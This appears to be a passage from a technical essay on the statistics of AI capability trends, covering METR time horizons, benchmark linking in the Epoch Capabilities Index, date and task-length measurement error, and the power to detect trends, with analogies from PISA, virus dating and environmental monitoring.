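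PISA's current method, which compares reported results with re-estimated ones, can also be applied to METR's revision. For the seven models whose old and new horizons METR lists side by side, the new values are on average only 4% lower, but the differences have a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings, or a factor of about 1.6. If these differences were unrelated to release dates, they would add scatter to the trend. But the estimates fell for the two models from 2023 and rose for the five from 2025, which made the trend line steeper.

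METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different underlying trend. It says this naturally happens when a pool of tasks is updated without rigid selection criteria. METR considers the new suite an improvement overall and accepts a small change in the quantity it estimates. The revision also convinced METR that it is important to define the distribution of tasks a time horizon refers to. School testers define what a test covers with a framework, a written plan of the required topics and skills.

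The unchanged doubling time since 2019 provides little information about the new tasks, because the three oldest models, which largely determine the long-run slope, did not attempt them.

### When two suites overlap

The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns against taking this as evidence that the change is within the expected error. The interval describes how the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. Shared tasks shift both estimates in the same direction, so the estimates should differ less than the interval suggests.

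A rough calculation shows how much less. Suppose every task has the same influence on the slope and contributes an independent error with variance $v$. For suites of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tasks with $n_{12}$ in common, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_2-b_1)=\sqrt{v\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}-\frac{2n_{12}}{n_1n_2}\right)}$$

METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks and changed 53 of those, usually the description or the estimated human time. Depending on whether a changed task counts as the same task, 155 or 102 tasks are common to both suites. The old interval corresponds to a standard error of 0.28 doublings a year, which gives a value for $v$:

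| Tasks in common | Expected standard error of the difference | Actual difference of 0.58 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 102 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| 155 | 0.17 | 3.3 |

Although the change would be unremarkable between unrelated suites, it is larger than the random choice of tasks would usually produce between suites that overlap as much as these do. This supports METR's view that the new tasks differ systematically from the old ones.

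The calculation probably overstates the case somewhat. The tasks do not have equal influence, and many of the new ones are long tasks that determine the horizons of the newest models, where an error strongly affects the slope. For those models, the suites overlap less than the task counts suggest. The formula also leaves out differences due to the change of software and the noise between runs.

METR could settle the question with a paired bootstrap. Each round would redraw the task families once for both suites, refit both trends and record the difference between them. The middle 95% of these differences would be the right interval for the change. It would also help to refit both trends using only the 102 unchanged tasks. If the two slopes then agreed, the change would have to come from the new and revised tasks. If the slopes still differed, the software or noise between runs would be responsible.

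A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving at software work in general has no strong reason to treat either suite as the correct measure. The difference between the suites therefore adds uncertainty. METR's interval for the new suite accounts for this uncertainty only to the extent that resampling the suite's existing task families resembles switching to a different suite. Two suites are too few to estimate how large such differences typically are.

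### Joining whole benchmarks

METR uses one suite for many years of models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, most of which are informative for only a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They model the score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

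where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all three sets of values at once and uses no release dates.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, serving the same purpose as PISA's common items. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the newest models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding. No single test can compare GPT-2 with the newest models, but models of intermediate ability have informative scores on tests of intermediate difficulty and link the two ends. The data include 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks.

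The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every $\alpha_b$. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its $\alpha$ to 1. The choice of zero doesn't affect the trend's slope, but the choice of unit rescales it. If WinoGrande's scores made its curve seem 10% too steep relative to the other benchmarks, the slope in index units would be 10% off. Growth in these units therefore means little until it is converted into a more familiar quantity.

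On this scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To interpret the result, Ho and colleagues related their capabilities to METR's time horizons and found that one unit corresponds to an increase of 3.69 in the natural logarithm of the horizon. The doubling time is then

$$\frac{\ln 2}{3.69\times0.55}\ \text{years} \approx 125\ \text{days}$$

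and the interval runs from 102 to 152 days. The paper gives about 5 months in one place and about 4 in another, and the formula supports the 4. The result is close to METR's 131 days, but it does not confirm it independently, because the conversion uses METR's horizons. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the factor of 3.69.

### Linking error in a joined index

Each new generation of benchmarks has to connect with the previous one, and an error in that connection moves all later models up or down together. Suppose each generation lasts $T$ years and each connection has an independent error $\ell$. A series of $L$ years has about $L/T$ connections. Their errors add up to about $\ell\sqrt{L/T}$, so the growth rate from one end to the other has an error of

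$$\frac{\ell\sqrt{L/T}}{L}=\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{LT}}$$

Doubling the length of a series halves the error of the slope when the test is fixed and the number of models stays the same, but with a chain of tests, the part of the error that comes from linking them falls by only 29%. The real index is less fragile than a chain because several benchmarks overlap at any time and their errors partly cancel. Still, the calculation shows that the index gains less from a long history than METR's trend does, and that long-lived benchmarks are valuable.

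The fit uses only a model's average score on each benchmark, so MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts as much as a test with a few dozen. If someone split MMLU into two similar halves and entered both, it would count double, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge as a flaw. The method's items are therefore the 38 benchmarks. Adding questions to each benchmark would reduce the linking error as little as adding pupils does in PISA. Using only a random half of the benchmarks would make that error about 1.4 times as large, however many questions remained.

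Ho and colleagues' main analysis leaves out models tested on three benchmarks or fewer, because they contribute little to the links. They report that the results stayed very similar when they varied this limit, so sparsely tested models are unlikely to drive the trend. This check does not test whether the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks, since the benchmarks stayed the same.

A comparison with METR's horizons suggests that combining benchmarks gives more stable results than a typical single benchmark. The combined index explains 85% of the variance in log horizons, while GPQA Diamond alone explains 75%. FrontierMath explains 97%, but it shares only about ten models with METR, and a high value is easy to get with so few points. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR, and the other 18 explained a median of 62%.

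The errors also differ systematically by developer. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and often worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. If programming benchmarks replaced image benchmarks over the years, Claude models would appear to improve faster and Gemini models more slowly. PISA handles a similar problem by using separate item difficulties for some groups of pupils, whereas the index uses the same benchmark difficulties for every model.

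The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the hardest to estimate. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. Their error bars show how far a single value can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. These bars measure sensitivity and are not confidence intervals, so they do not show how much the values would vary with other benchmarks. A jackknife that left out one benchmark at a time and refitted the trend would measure this directly. It would have to leave out closely related benchmarks together, like the questions of one PISA unit.

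### Benchmarks with dated items

Some benchmarks change their items on purpose to avoid leaks. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and records when each appeared. An evaluator can then limit the test to problems published after a model's training data ended, which the model cannot have memorised.

The drawback is that models from different years answer different problems. Suppose capability doubles twice a year while the difficulty of new contest problems doubles once a year. If each model attempts only the problems published just after its release, capability will seem to double only once a year. Slow progress and harder problems can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

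Evaluators can use old models to compare the difficulty of problems from different years. They can test a model from 2024 fairly on later problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026, because those problems appeared after its training. Since the model stays the same, a drop in its score from one year's problems to the next means the newer problems are harder for it. New models can't be used for the same comparison on older problems, because they may have seen those problems in training.

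Such a link needs many problems. With 100 problems a year, a model that solves about 40% of them has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points on each year's score and 6.9 points on the difference between two years. A real fall of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Testing ten old models instead of one would help less than it seems, because they would all attempt the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones. The old models must also be strong enough to solve some of the new problems, or their scores fall to zero and no longer provide a link.

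The data of Ho and colleagues include LiveBench, another benchmark that regularly replaces its questions. LiveBench scores alone predicted METR's horizons worse than the average horizon would have. The changing questions could be one reason, but SWE-bench Verified did as badly with a fixed set, so the result is not evidence against replacing questions. An evaluator who replaces questions can limit the problem by keeping some unpublished ones unchanged from year to year, as PISA does, and by running a few old models on every new set.

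## Errors in the dates and in the difficulty labels

A least-squares line allows for errors in each point's vertical coordinate but treats the horizontal coordinate as exact. METR's method uses two horizontal coordinates, the models' release dates for the trend line and the human times of the tasks for each model's success curve. Errors in either can bias the slope as well as make it less certain, and testing more models does not remove the bias.

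### How wrong dates flatten a trend

Suppose each recorded date is the true date plus a random error unrelated to the model's true date or horizon. Among the models with the latest recorded dates, more will have dates that are too late than too early. Their horizons are therefore lower than they would be if the recorded dates were correct, which lowers the right-hand end of the line. The opposite happens at the left-hand end, so the line becomes flatter. Statisticians call this problem "errors in variables" and call the flattening "attenuation".

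The least-squares slope is the covariance of date and log horizon divided by the variance of the dates. Random date errors leave the covariance unchanged on average but add to the variance. With many models, the fitted slope is therefore close to

$$b = \lambda\, b_{\text{true}}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(D^*)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

where $D^*$ is the true date and $u$ its error. If the errors have a standard deviation of three months, their variance is 0.0625 squared years. Models spread evenly over $L$ years have a date variance of $L^2/12$. With a true slope of 1.76 doublings a year, the result depends heavily on the period:

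| Period | Variance of true dates | $\lambda$ | Fitted slope | Fitted doubling time (true value 207 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3.00 | 0.98 | 1.72 | 211 days |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 0.84 | 1.48 | 246 days |

The same errors lengthen the estimated doubling time by 2% over six years of data and by 19% over two. Adding more models would narrow the interval around the flattened slope but would not bring the estimate closer to the true slope.

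The scatter of the points limits how much attenuation there can be. If all the scatter came from wrong dates and the horizons were exact, the analyst should swap the axes, regress date on log horizon and invert the result. This gives a slope of $b/R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in log horizons that the line explains. Apart from chance, the true slope lies between $b$ and $b/R^2$. For the frontier models up to o3, the limits are:

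| Models | $R^2$ | Doubling time if dates are exact (days) | If wrong dates cause all the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, from 2019 | 0.98 | 207.5 | 203 |
| Nine, from GPT-4 | 0.88 | 189 | 166 |
| Seven, from 2024 | 0.96 | 115 | 110 |

Random date errors can therefore have flattened METR's long trend by only 2 or 3%. The trend through the seven recent models would be very sensitive to wrong dates because they cover less than a year. But at their pace of 3.2 doublings a year, date errors of three months would scatter the points by about 0.8 doublings. The observed scatter is 0.25 doublings, so the dates must be more accurate than that.

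### What counts as a model's date

The limit of $b/R^2$ applies only to errors that are unrelated to the date. If the choice of date affects old and new models differently, it can change the line's slope without adding scatter.

Kwa and colleagues use announcement dates, which come later than the end of training. If the delay were always the same, using the end of training would shift the trend line earlier without changing the doubling time. If developers had held back the three models before 2023 for six months longer than the later ones, dating all twelve by the end of training would raise the doubling time from 207.5 to 229 days. Announcement and release dates can also differ. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released the full model only in November, and using the later date would lower the doubling time to 193 days.

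The date of testing is the wrong choice for a trend in what developers can build, because a model does not improve while it is stored. Virologists have the same problem with frozen strains. Rambaut, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the temporal structure of heterochronous sequences using TempEst (formerly Path-O-Gen)*, advise dating such a strain by when it went into storage, not by when a laboratory sequenced it. In their swine influenza data, a stored vaccine lineage lies visibly below the trend because it did not evolve while in storage.

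Two models in METR's series are harder to date. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested two later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and gave them the originals' release dates. This is correct if the stand-ins are equivalent. If they had twice the horizons of the originals, the true slope would be steeper, with a doubling time of 196 days.

### When an item's solution date is uncertain

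An analyst can also turn the trend around and ask when AI first solved each item. With the human time $t_i$ of item $i$, the trend becomes

$$T_i = c + \frac{\log_2 t_i}{b} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the date of the first solution and $b$ is again in doublings a year. Evaluators rarely observe $T_i$ exactly. If GPT-3 fails an item and GPT-3.5 solves it, and nobody tested the models released in between, the first solution could belong to any of them. The date lies somewhere between May 2020 and March 2022. Statisticians call such a value interval-censored.

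The correct fit uses the whole interval. The trend predicts a cumulative probability distribution $F_i$ for $T_i$. If the model released at date $L$ failed item $i$ and the next tested model, released at $R$, solved it, the item contributes $F_i(R)-F_i(L)$ to the likelihood. An item that no model has solved contributes $1-F_i(L)$, where $L$ is now the release date of the latest tested model. An item that the oldest tested model solved contributes $F_i(R)$, where $R$ is that model's release date.

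If the true solution date is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, using $R$ as the date is on average 11 months too late for the items that GPT-3.5 was first to solve. It is less than a month too late for the items that o3 solved and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven weeks earlier, did not. Using $R$ therefore puts the two groups 3.1 years apart, while the midpoints of their intervals are 3.9 years apart, so growth looks about 27% too fast. Using midpoints avoids most of this error. Leaving out the unsolved items creates a different error, because the hard items that remain are those that AI solved unusually early.

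With the date on the vertical axis, random errors in the human times, rather than in the dates, flatten the line. A flatter line means fewer years per doubling, which makes growth look faster. For items spread evenly from 1 minute to 30 hours, with human times typically off by a factor of two, the estimated doubling time would be about 9% too short.

### What choosing record-setters does

The record-setting models in METR's trend are better than the average model of their time, and part of their advantage may be luck in the measurement. A constant advantage would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But the advantage may have grown, because developers now release far more models and the best of a larger group tends to be further above average. A growing advantage would steepen the line.

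Suppose evaluators went from testing one model a year to testing ten a year over six years, and the models varied around the average trend with a standard deviation of 0.56 doublings. The best of ten would be about 0.86 doublings above average. This would add 0.14 doublings a year to the slope of a trend drawn through each year's best model, or 8% of METR's long-run rate.

Whether this is an error depends on what the slope should describe. If it should describe how fast the best available AI improves, only the part due to lucky measurements is an error, because some of the ten models really are better than average. If that luck had a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings, as assumed earlier, it would account for a fifth of the advantage, or about 0.03 doublings a year. The whole 0.14 is bias if the slope should describe the progress of a typical new model.

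Measurement error also makes a series of records rise even if the models don't improve. Sixteen equally capable models, with random measurement errors of 0.56 doublings, would set three or four records on average, and the last record would be about one doubling above the true level. METR's series rises by more than eleven doublings, so measurement error can't explain the long trend. But two or three small records within a few months may be due to measurement error alone.

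### Testing whether the dates carry a signal

Biologists who estimate how fast a virus evolves fit almost the same kind of line. They collect gene sequences from different years, reconstruct the family tree and measure each sequence's genetic distance from the root. TempEst, the program that Rambaut and colleagues describe, plots this distance against the sampling date. If evolution is steady, the expected distance of sequence $i$ is

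$$E[d_i]=u\,(t_i-t_r)$$

where $t_i$ is the sampling date, $t_r$ the date of the root and $u$ the rate of evolution. The slope of the plot gives the rate, and the point where the line reaches zero gives the date of the root.

Rambaut and colleagues recommend looking at this plot before any formal analysis, to see whether distance rises with date at all. Programs that date a family tree assume a rate above zero, so they can produce a convincing timescale from data with no signal of time. In the examples, sampling date explained 80% of the variation in genetic distance for 1,441 influenza sequences from 2001 to 2006, but only 13% for 167 hepatitis C sequences from 1988 to 2008. A longer period does not guarantee a clearer signal. The plot also reveals wrong dates. One influenza sequence labelled 1968 lay so far from the line that it probably came from a much later virus, and the database has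 since withdrawn it.

Rambaut and colleagues warn against using the $R^2$ or the p-value of this line as a formal test, because sequences with a common ancestor are not independent. A more formal check is the date-randomisation test, in which researchers repeatedly shuffle the dates among the sequences and re-estimate the rate. If the true dates do not give a clearly different rate from the shuffled ones, the data cannot support an estimate. *Inferring demographic parameters in bacterial genomic data* reports that a set of tuberculosis genomes failed this test in two programs, with 20 shuffles in one and 100 in the other.

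A simple shuffle of the dates can wrongly suggest that they carry a signal if sequences from the same date are also close relatives. The review *Inferences from tip‐calibrated phylogenies* recommends shuffling whole clusters instead, and widening the range of sampling dates if the data fail the test. The study *Evolutionary history and global spatiotemporal pattern of alfalfa mosaic virus* used a newer alternative, which compares a statistical model that has the true dates with one that treats all samples as equally old. The dates carry a signal if they clearly improve the fit.

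In *Time Clustered Sampling Can Inflate the Inferred Substitution Rate*, Pedersen, Frandsen and colleagues (2015) analysed ten sets of sequences from two types of foot-and-mouth disease virus. Six sets came from single outbreaks, two contained samples spread over six or seven decades, and two combined both kinds. The researchers shuffled the dates of each set ten times to test whether the real dates carried a clear signal. Three of the ten sets lacked a clear signal when the virus population was assumed to grow exponentially, and five did when it was assumed to be constant. One of the sets without a clear signal had 28 samples spread over 71 years.

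Some of the bunched samples passed the test but still gave a misleading rate. For one type of the virus, single outbreaks gave rates 18 to 90 times as high as spread-out samples did. Pedersen and colleagues explain that a virus accumulates many mutations during an outbreak, most of which later die out, so samples from a short period show the rate of new mutations instead of the rate of lasting change. Adding 59 outbreak samples to 24 spread-out ones raised the estimated long-term rate about sixfold under two of their three population models and doubled it under the third.

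Uneven dates can also leave very few effective data points. *Pan-genome Analysis of Ancient and Modern Salmonella enterica* notes that a regression on one ancient genome and many modern ones is basically a line through two points. The study therefore added two more genomes from 1545.

An AI evaluator could also shuffle release dates to test whether a trend could arise by chance. With three models there are only six possible orders, so a perfectly rising series comes up by chance one time in six. A series of record-setters will pass almost any such test once it has enough models, because choosing record-setters already puts the horizons in rising order. A fair test would shuffle the dates of all tested models, then choose the record-setters again and refit the line after each shuffle.

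### Carrying date errors through the analysis

Featherstone, Ingle and colleagues (2025), in *How does date-rounding affect phylodynamic inference for public health?*, compared results from exact and rounded dates. Health agencies often publish only the month or year of a sample to protect patients, and analysts then usually assume it was taken in the middle of that period. For 112 coronavirus genomes from an outbreak of about two months in Australia, rounding to the month raised the estimated rate of evolution 2.7-fold. For 60 influenza genomes from 2000 to 2005, rounding to the month changed the estimated rate by less than 1%, and rounding to the year lowered it by 9%.

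The direction of the bias varied, and rounding to the month lowered the estimated rate for a set of influenza genomes from 2009. Attenuation does not explain these results. Rounding to the middle of a month hardly flattens a plain regression, because the true dates of samples from one month average out to roughly the assumed date. The programs in this study also use the number of different sequences that share a date, so rounded dates can look like a burst of change. Featherstone and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that rounding becomes a problem when the rounding period is longer than the typical time between two genetic changes, which is about 12 days for the coronavirus and over two years for tuberculosis.

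Researchers who reconstruct past climate and sea level often have only inexact dates. The radiocarbon age of a sediment layer can be wrong by decades, although the order of the layers is usually clear. Many of these researchers therefore use Bayesian models that estimate the true ages together with the trend, so uncertainty in the ages widens the interval for the rate of change.

It is not enough to redraw every date around its recorded value and refit the line. The recorded dates already contain one dose of error, and redrawing adds a second. For the nine frontier models from GPT-4 to o3, assumed date errors of three months would have these effects:

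| Treatment of the dates | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| taken as exact | 189 days |
| redrawn around the recorded dates | 216 days |
| corrected for attenuation | 162 days |

Redrawing moves the estimate further from the truth. The corrected value slightly exceeds the 166-day limit set by the scatter, so three months is about the largest random error these nine dates could have.

### Noise in the human times

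METR knows release dates to the day, but it knows the lengths of its tasks much less precisely. In its March 2026 note, METR compared different people's timings of the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with timings made afterward. About 80% of single timings are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The standard deviation is 1.1 doublings for single timings and 1.5 for estimates. Averaging four successful timings would reduce the error from 1.1 to 0.56 doublings.

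This noise also flattens each model's success curve, because some tasks labelled as long are really short and some labelled as short are really long. The effect on the 50% horizon depends on where that horizon falls in the suite's range of task lengths. In the middle of the range, overestimated and underestimated lengths roughly cancel out. At the upper end, the labels are mostly overestimates, because the suite has no even longer tasks that could be mislabelled into that range. A model that solves these tasks therefore gets a 50% horizon that is too long. The 80% horizon comes out too short, because a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

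METR estimated the size of the bias with simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. This method adds more noise to the data, measures how the results change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors of the size it had measured, using smaller factors for tasks that more people had completed. It left the very short SWAA tasks unchanged. For each of several noise levels, it created 200 noisy data sets and refitted the horizons. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results and extended it back by the amount of noise it had originally measured.

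The two-year example with wrong dates shows why this method can work. The original errors reduced the slope to 84.2% of its true value, and adding a second set of errors of the same size would reduce it to 72.7%. The second set therefore multiplies the slope by 0.864. Dividing 84.2% by 0.864 gives 97.5%, which recovers most of the loss without using the true dates. The method needs a good estimate of how large the errors are, and the result depends on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate.

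For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gives a horizon of 12 hours, and SIMEX lowers it by 36% to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts the likely reduction for frontier models at about 30% but cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The range is wide because extra noise left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and increased it by 150% in others. Correcting for the noise could therefore mean dividing the horizon by anything from 1 to 2.5, which gives a reduction of 0 to 60%.

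Two other results in the note make a moderate correction plausible. When all models' curves shared a single steepness, SIMEX lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 6%, but that fit started from a lower value, and its corrected horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes is close to the other corrected horizon. When METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15% and some stayed above 8 hours, so the long horizons are not due to a few tasks whose lengths were grossly overestimated.

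A correction of this size would matter much less for the slope if it applied to all models. But METR found little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise raises only the newest end of the line. A rough calculation from end points shows the effect on the doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.6, if only that model's horizon is too long:

| Starting model | Horizon as measured | 30% lower | 60% lower |
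|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 180 days | 187 days | 199 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 138 days | 148 days | 166 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 95 days | 110 days | 148 days |

The correction hardly changes the seven-year rate, but the most extreme correction would remove much of the apparent acceleration over the last year. The slope of a fitted line would change less than these end-point rates because it also depends on the models in between.

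In their sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues also multiplied every task length by a random factor to see how the forecast date for AI that can complete month-long tasks would vary. This shows how much random errors in task length could change the forecast, but it adds noise to lengths that already contain errors and does not remove the bias those errors cause.

### Labels that are wrong by different amounts

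Systematic errors in task lengths can affect the slope even more than random ones. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where each task is labeled with the estimated time an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. They suspect the labels caused the difference, because METR's contractors took longer than the labeled times, especially on the easiest tasks.

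Difficulty labels that are too low only for the shorter tasks can double the trend's slope. Suppose the best horizon really rises from 16 minutes to 64, which is two doublings. If the labels are right for the longer tasks but a quarter of the true value for the shorter ones, the horizon seems to rise from 4 minutes to 64, which is four doublings in the same time.

Difficulty labels based on human completion time also depend on who is timed. On a small set of METR's internal programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio varies with task length, labels based on contractors' times would give a different doubling time from labels based on staff times.

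### Where longer does not mean harder

Even exact human times would not settle how difficult a task is for AI. The finding by Nguyen and Fithian that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes comes from a smooth curve $f$, which converts human time into difficulty. A model's log horizon is then

$$\log_2 h_m = f^{-1}(\text{ability of } m)$$

Where $f$ is nearly flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. If difficulty rose a fifth as fast between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere, then at METR's long-run pace the horizon would cross that range in about 5 months instead of 27.

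METR's published horizons show no such jump, because METR's method treats $f$ as a straight line and so spreads the change evenly. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.996, a closer match than the horizons from their own model gave. They conclude that METR may inadvertently be measuring general ability in units of time. If so, METR's trend line is good evidence of steady growth in ability, but the times on its axis are unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes.

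The flat stretch mainly affects the slope of trends that start around GPT-4, whose horizon lies inside it. Beyond 30 hours, METR has no tasks to estimate $f$ from. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relationship for longer tasks, so equal gains in ability could produce much larger or much smaller gains in the horizon.

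## The chance of detecting a trend or a change in it

Accurate dates and task lengths remove bias from a slope, but the slope still has a standard error, which determines how large an effect must be before an analyst can expect to detect it. Many claims about AI progress concern effects close to that size.

### From a standard error to a detectable effect

A conventional test at the 5% level calls an effect significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates fall short of the threshold, so the power is only 50%. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore be

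$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96+0.84)\,\mathrm{SE} \approx 2.8\,\mathrm{SE}$$

This is the smallest detectable difference. It rises to 3.2 standard errors for 90% power and 3.6 for 95%. With few dated points, Student's t makes it larger still. For seven points, it is about 3.5 standard errors at 80% power.

On the new task suite, METR's interval for the slope since 2023 is 2.27 to 3.41 doublings a year. This corresponds to a standard error of 0.29, so the smallest detectable difference in slope is about 0.8 doublings a year.

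It is easier to detect that horizons are growing than to measure how fast. The estimated slope of 2.79 is almost ten standard errors above zero, and growth would probably have been detectable even if the doubling time had been 450 days. The fit can reliably distinguish a doubling time of 131 days from one of 184 days or more, or from one of 101 days or less, but not from values in between.

A change in the rate is much harder to establish than the trend itself, because the analyst has to compare two slopes. Suppose the models are evenly spaced and the analyst splits the series in the middle. Each half has half the points and half the span, so its date spread is an eighth of the whole. The variance of each slope is therefore eight times that of the overall slope, and the variance of their difference is sixteen times as large. This makes the standard error of the change four times that of the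 overall slope. In a long series, the factor is the same if the two lines are required to meet in the middle.

By this rule, the series since 2023 could reliably show a change in slope midway through only if the change were larger than about 3.3 doublings a year, more than the whole estimated slope. A test for acceleration in 2024 therefore has to use the older models.

### Why a lucky finding is usually too large

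Low power also distorts the results of studies that do find an effect. If the true effect is one standard error, an estimate becomes significant only when chance pushes it to about twice the true value. Someone who hears only about significant results will therefore hear exaggerated ones, and sometimes results with the wrong sign. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors in 2014. For normally distributed estimates, their size depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error:

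| True effect in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 1.7 times | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | practically none |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | practically none |

The exaggeration comes from selecting estimates that are significant, so a study that reports its estimate either way does not have this bias. But people rarely discuss a possible acceleration unless the newest models look unusually good, which is also a form of selection.

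### How many years a trend takes to appear

Environmental scientists often plan measurements decades ahead, so they ask how long a monitoring station must run before it can detect a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for monthly data:

$$n^* = \left[\frac{3.3\,\sigma_N}{|\omega_0|}\sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}}\right]^{2/3}$$

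$n^*$ is the number of years needed to detect the trend, $\omega_0$ is the trend per year and $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise after removing the seasonal cycle. The autocorrelation $\phi$ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. The factor of 3.3 comes from 90% power and a significance threshold of two standard errors.

The exponent of 2/3 follows from the date spread. A series of $n$ years has $12n$ monthly points, so its date spread is about $n^2\cdot 12n/12$, or $n^3$. Without autocorrelation, the standard error of the slope is $\sigma_N/n^{3/2}$, and solving for $n$ gives that exponent. Halving the noise therefore shortens the wait by 37%.

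Autocorrelation increases the time needed to detect a trend because a month with high values is often followed by another, and such runs look like short trends. With $\phi=0.5$, the fraction under the root is 3, so three months of data provide about as much information as one independent month. For noise of 10% and a trend of 5% per decade, the required time rises from 16.3 years without autocorrelation to 23.4 years with it.

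One of the paper's examples uses ozone measurements from Tateno in Japan. The trend was 0.3% a year, and the autocorrelation was 0.32. Each month added new noise of 3.1%, which makes a total $\sigma_N$ of about 3.3%. The expression in brackets is then about 50, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives a detection time of 13.6 years. But an analyst has to estimate the autocorrelation from data, and with two years of measurements could say only that the trend would take between 9 and 20 years to detect. With five years of data, the range would be about 11 to 17 years.

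The best place to measure a trend depends on both its expected size and the noise in the data. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a trend in ultraviolet radiation of 5% per decade would take 16 years to detect in Tucson and 20 in Detroit, because Tucson's data were less noisy. But they expected a larger trend in Detroit, and detecting the trend expected at each site would take 26 years in Detroit and 30 in Tucson. An AI evaluator could likewise compare benchmarks by dividing the expected yearly rise by the scatter, instead of choosing the benchmark with the smallest error bars.

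A change of instrument in the middle of a series can raise or lower all later values. If the size of this jump is unknown, it has to be estimated together with the trend. Estimating a jump halfway through the series doubles the slope's standard error and makes the time needed to detect the trend about 1.6 times as long. In one ultraviolet example, the required time rises from 11.9 years to 18.9. Ignoring the jump is worse because it biases the slope. An ignored jump of half a doubling in the middle of a six-year horizon series would add 0.125 doublings a year to the estimated slope, and in a two-year series 0.375.

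When one instrument replaces another, running both for a while reduces the loss of precision in the trend estimate. In a ten-year monthly series with an autocorrelation of 0.5, an unknown jump halfway through makes the trend's standard error 1.8 times as large. An independent estimate of the jump, with an error a third as large as the new noise added each month, reduces this factor to 1.2. METR's rerun of 14 older models on its new suite similarly helps to estimate the jump between suites.

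### The same formula for AI models

For $k$ frontier models a year, 80% power and no autocorrelation, the formula becomes

$$n^* = \left[\frac{2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{12/k}}{|\omega|}\right]^{2/3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical miss from the line and $\omega$ the slope or slope difference to detect. METR's old suite has about six record-setting models a year since 2024, and the typical miss for the twelve models up to o3 is 0.56 doublings. Growth at the long-run pace of 1.76 doublings a year would then take 1.2 years to detect. If the long-run pace were known exactly, an acceleration of one doubling a year would take 1.7 years and one of half a doubling would take 2.7. An acceleration of one doubling a year that began in January 2024 would therefore have become reliably visible only around September 2025.

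These times are minimums because the formula ignores errors shared between models and treats the scatter as known. Autocorrelation would lengthen the times, but it is hard to measure in such a short series. The correlation between one model's miss and the next is about 0.01, but with only twelve models this estimate could easily be wrong by 0.3.

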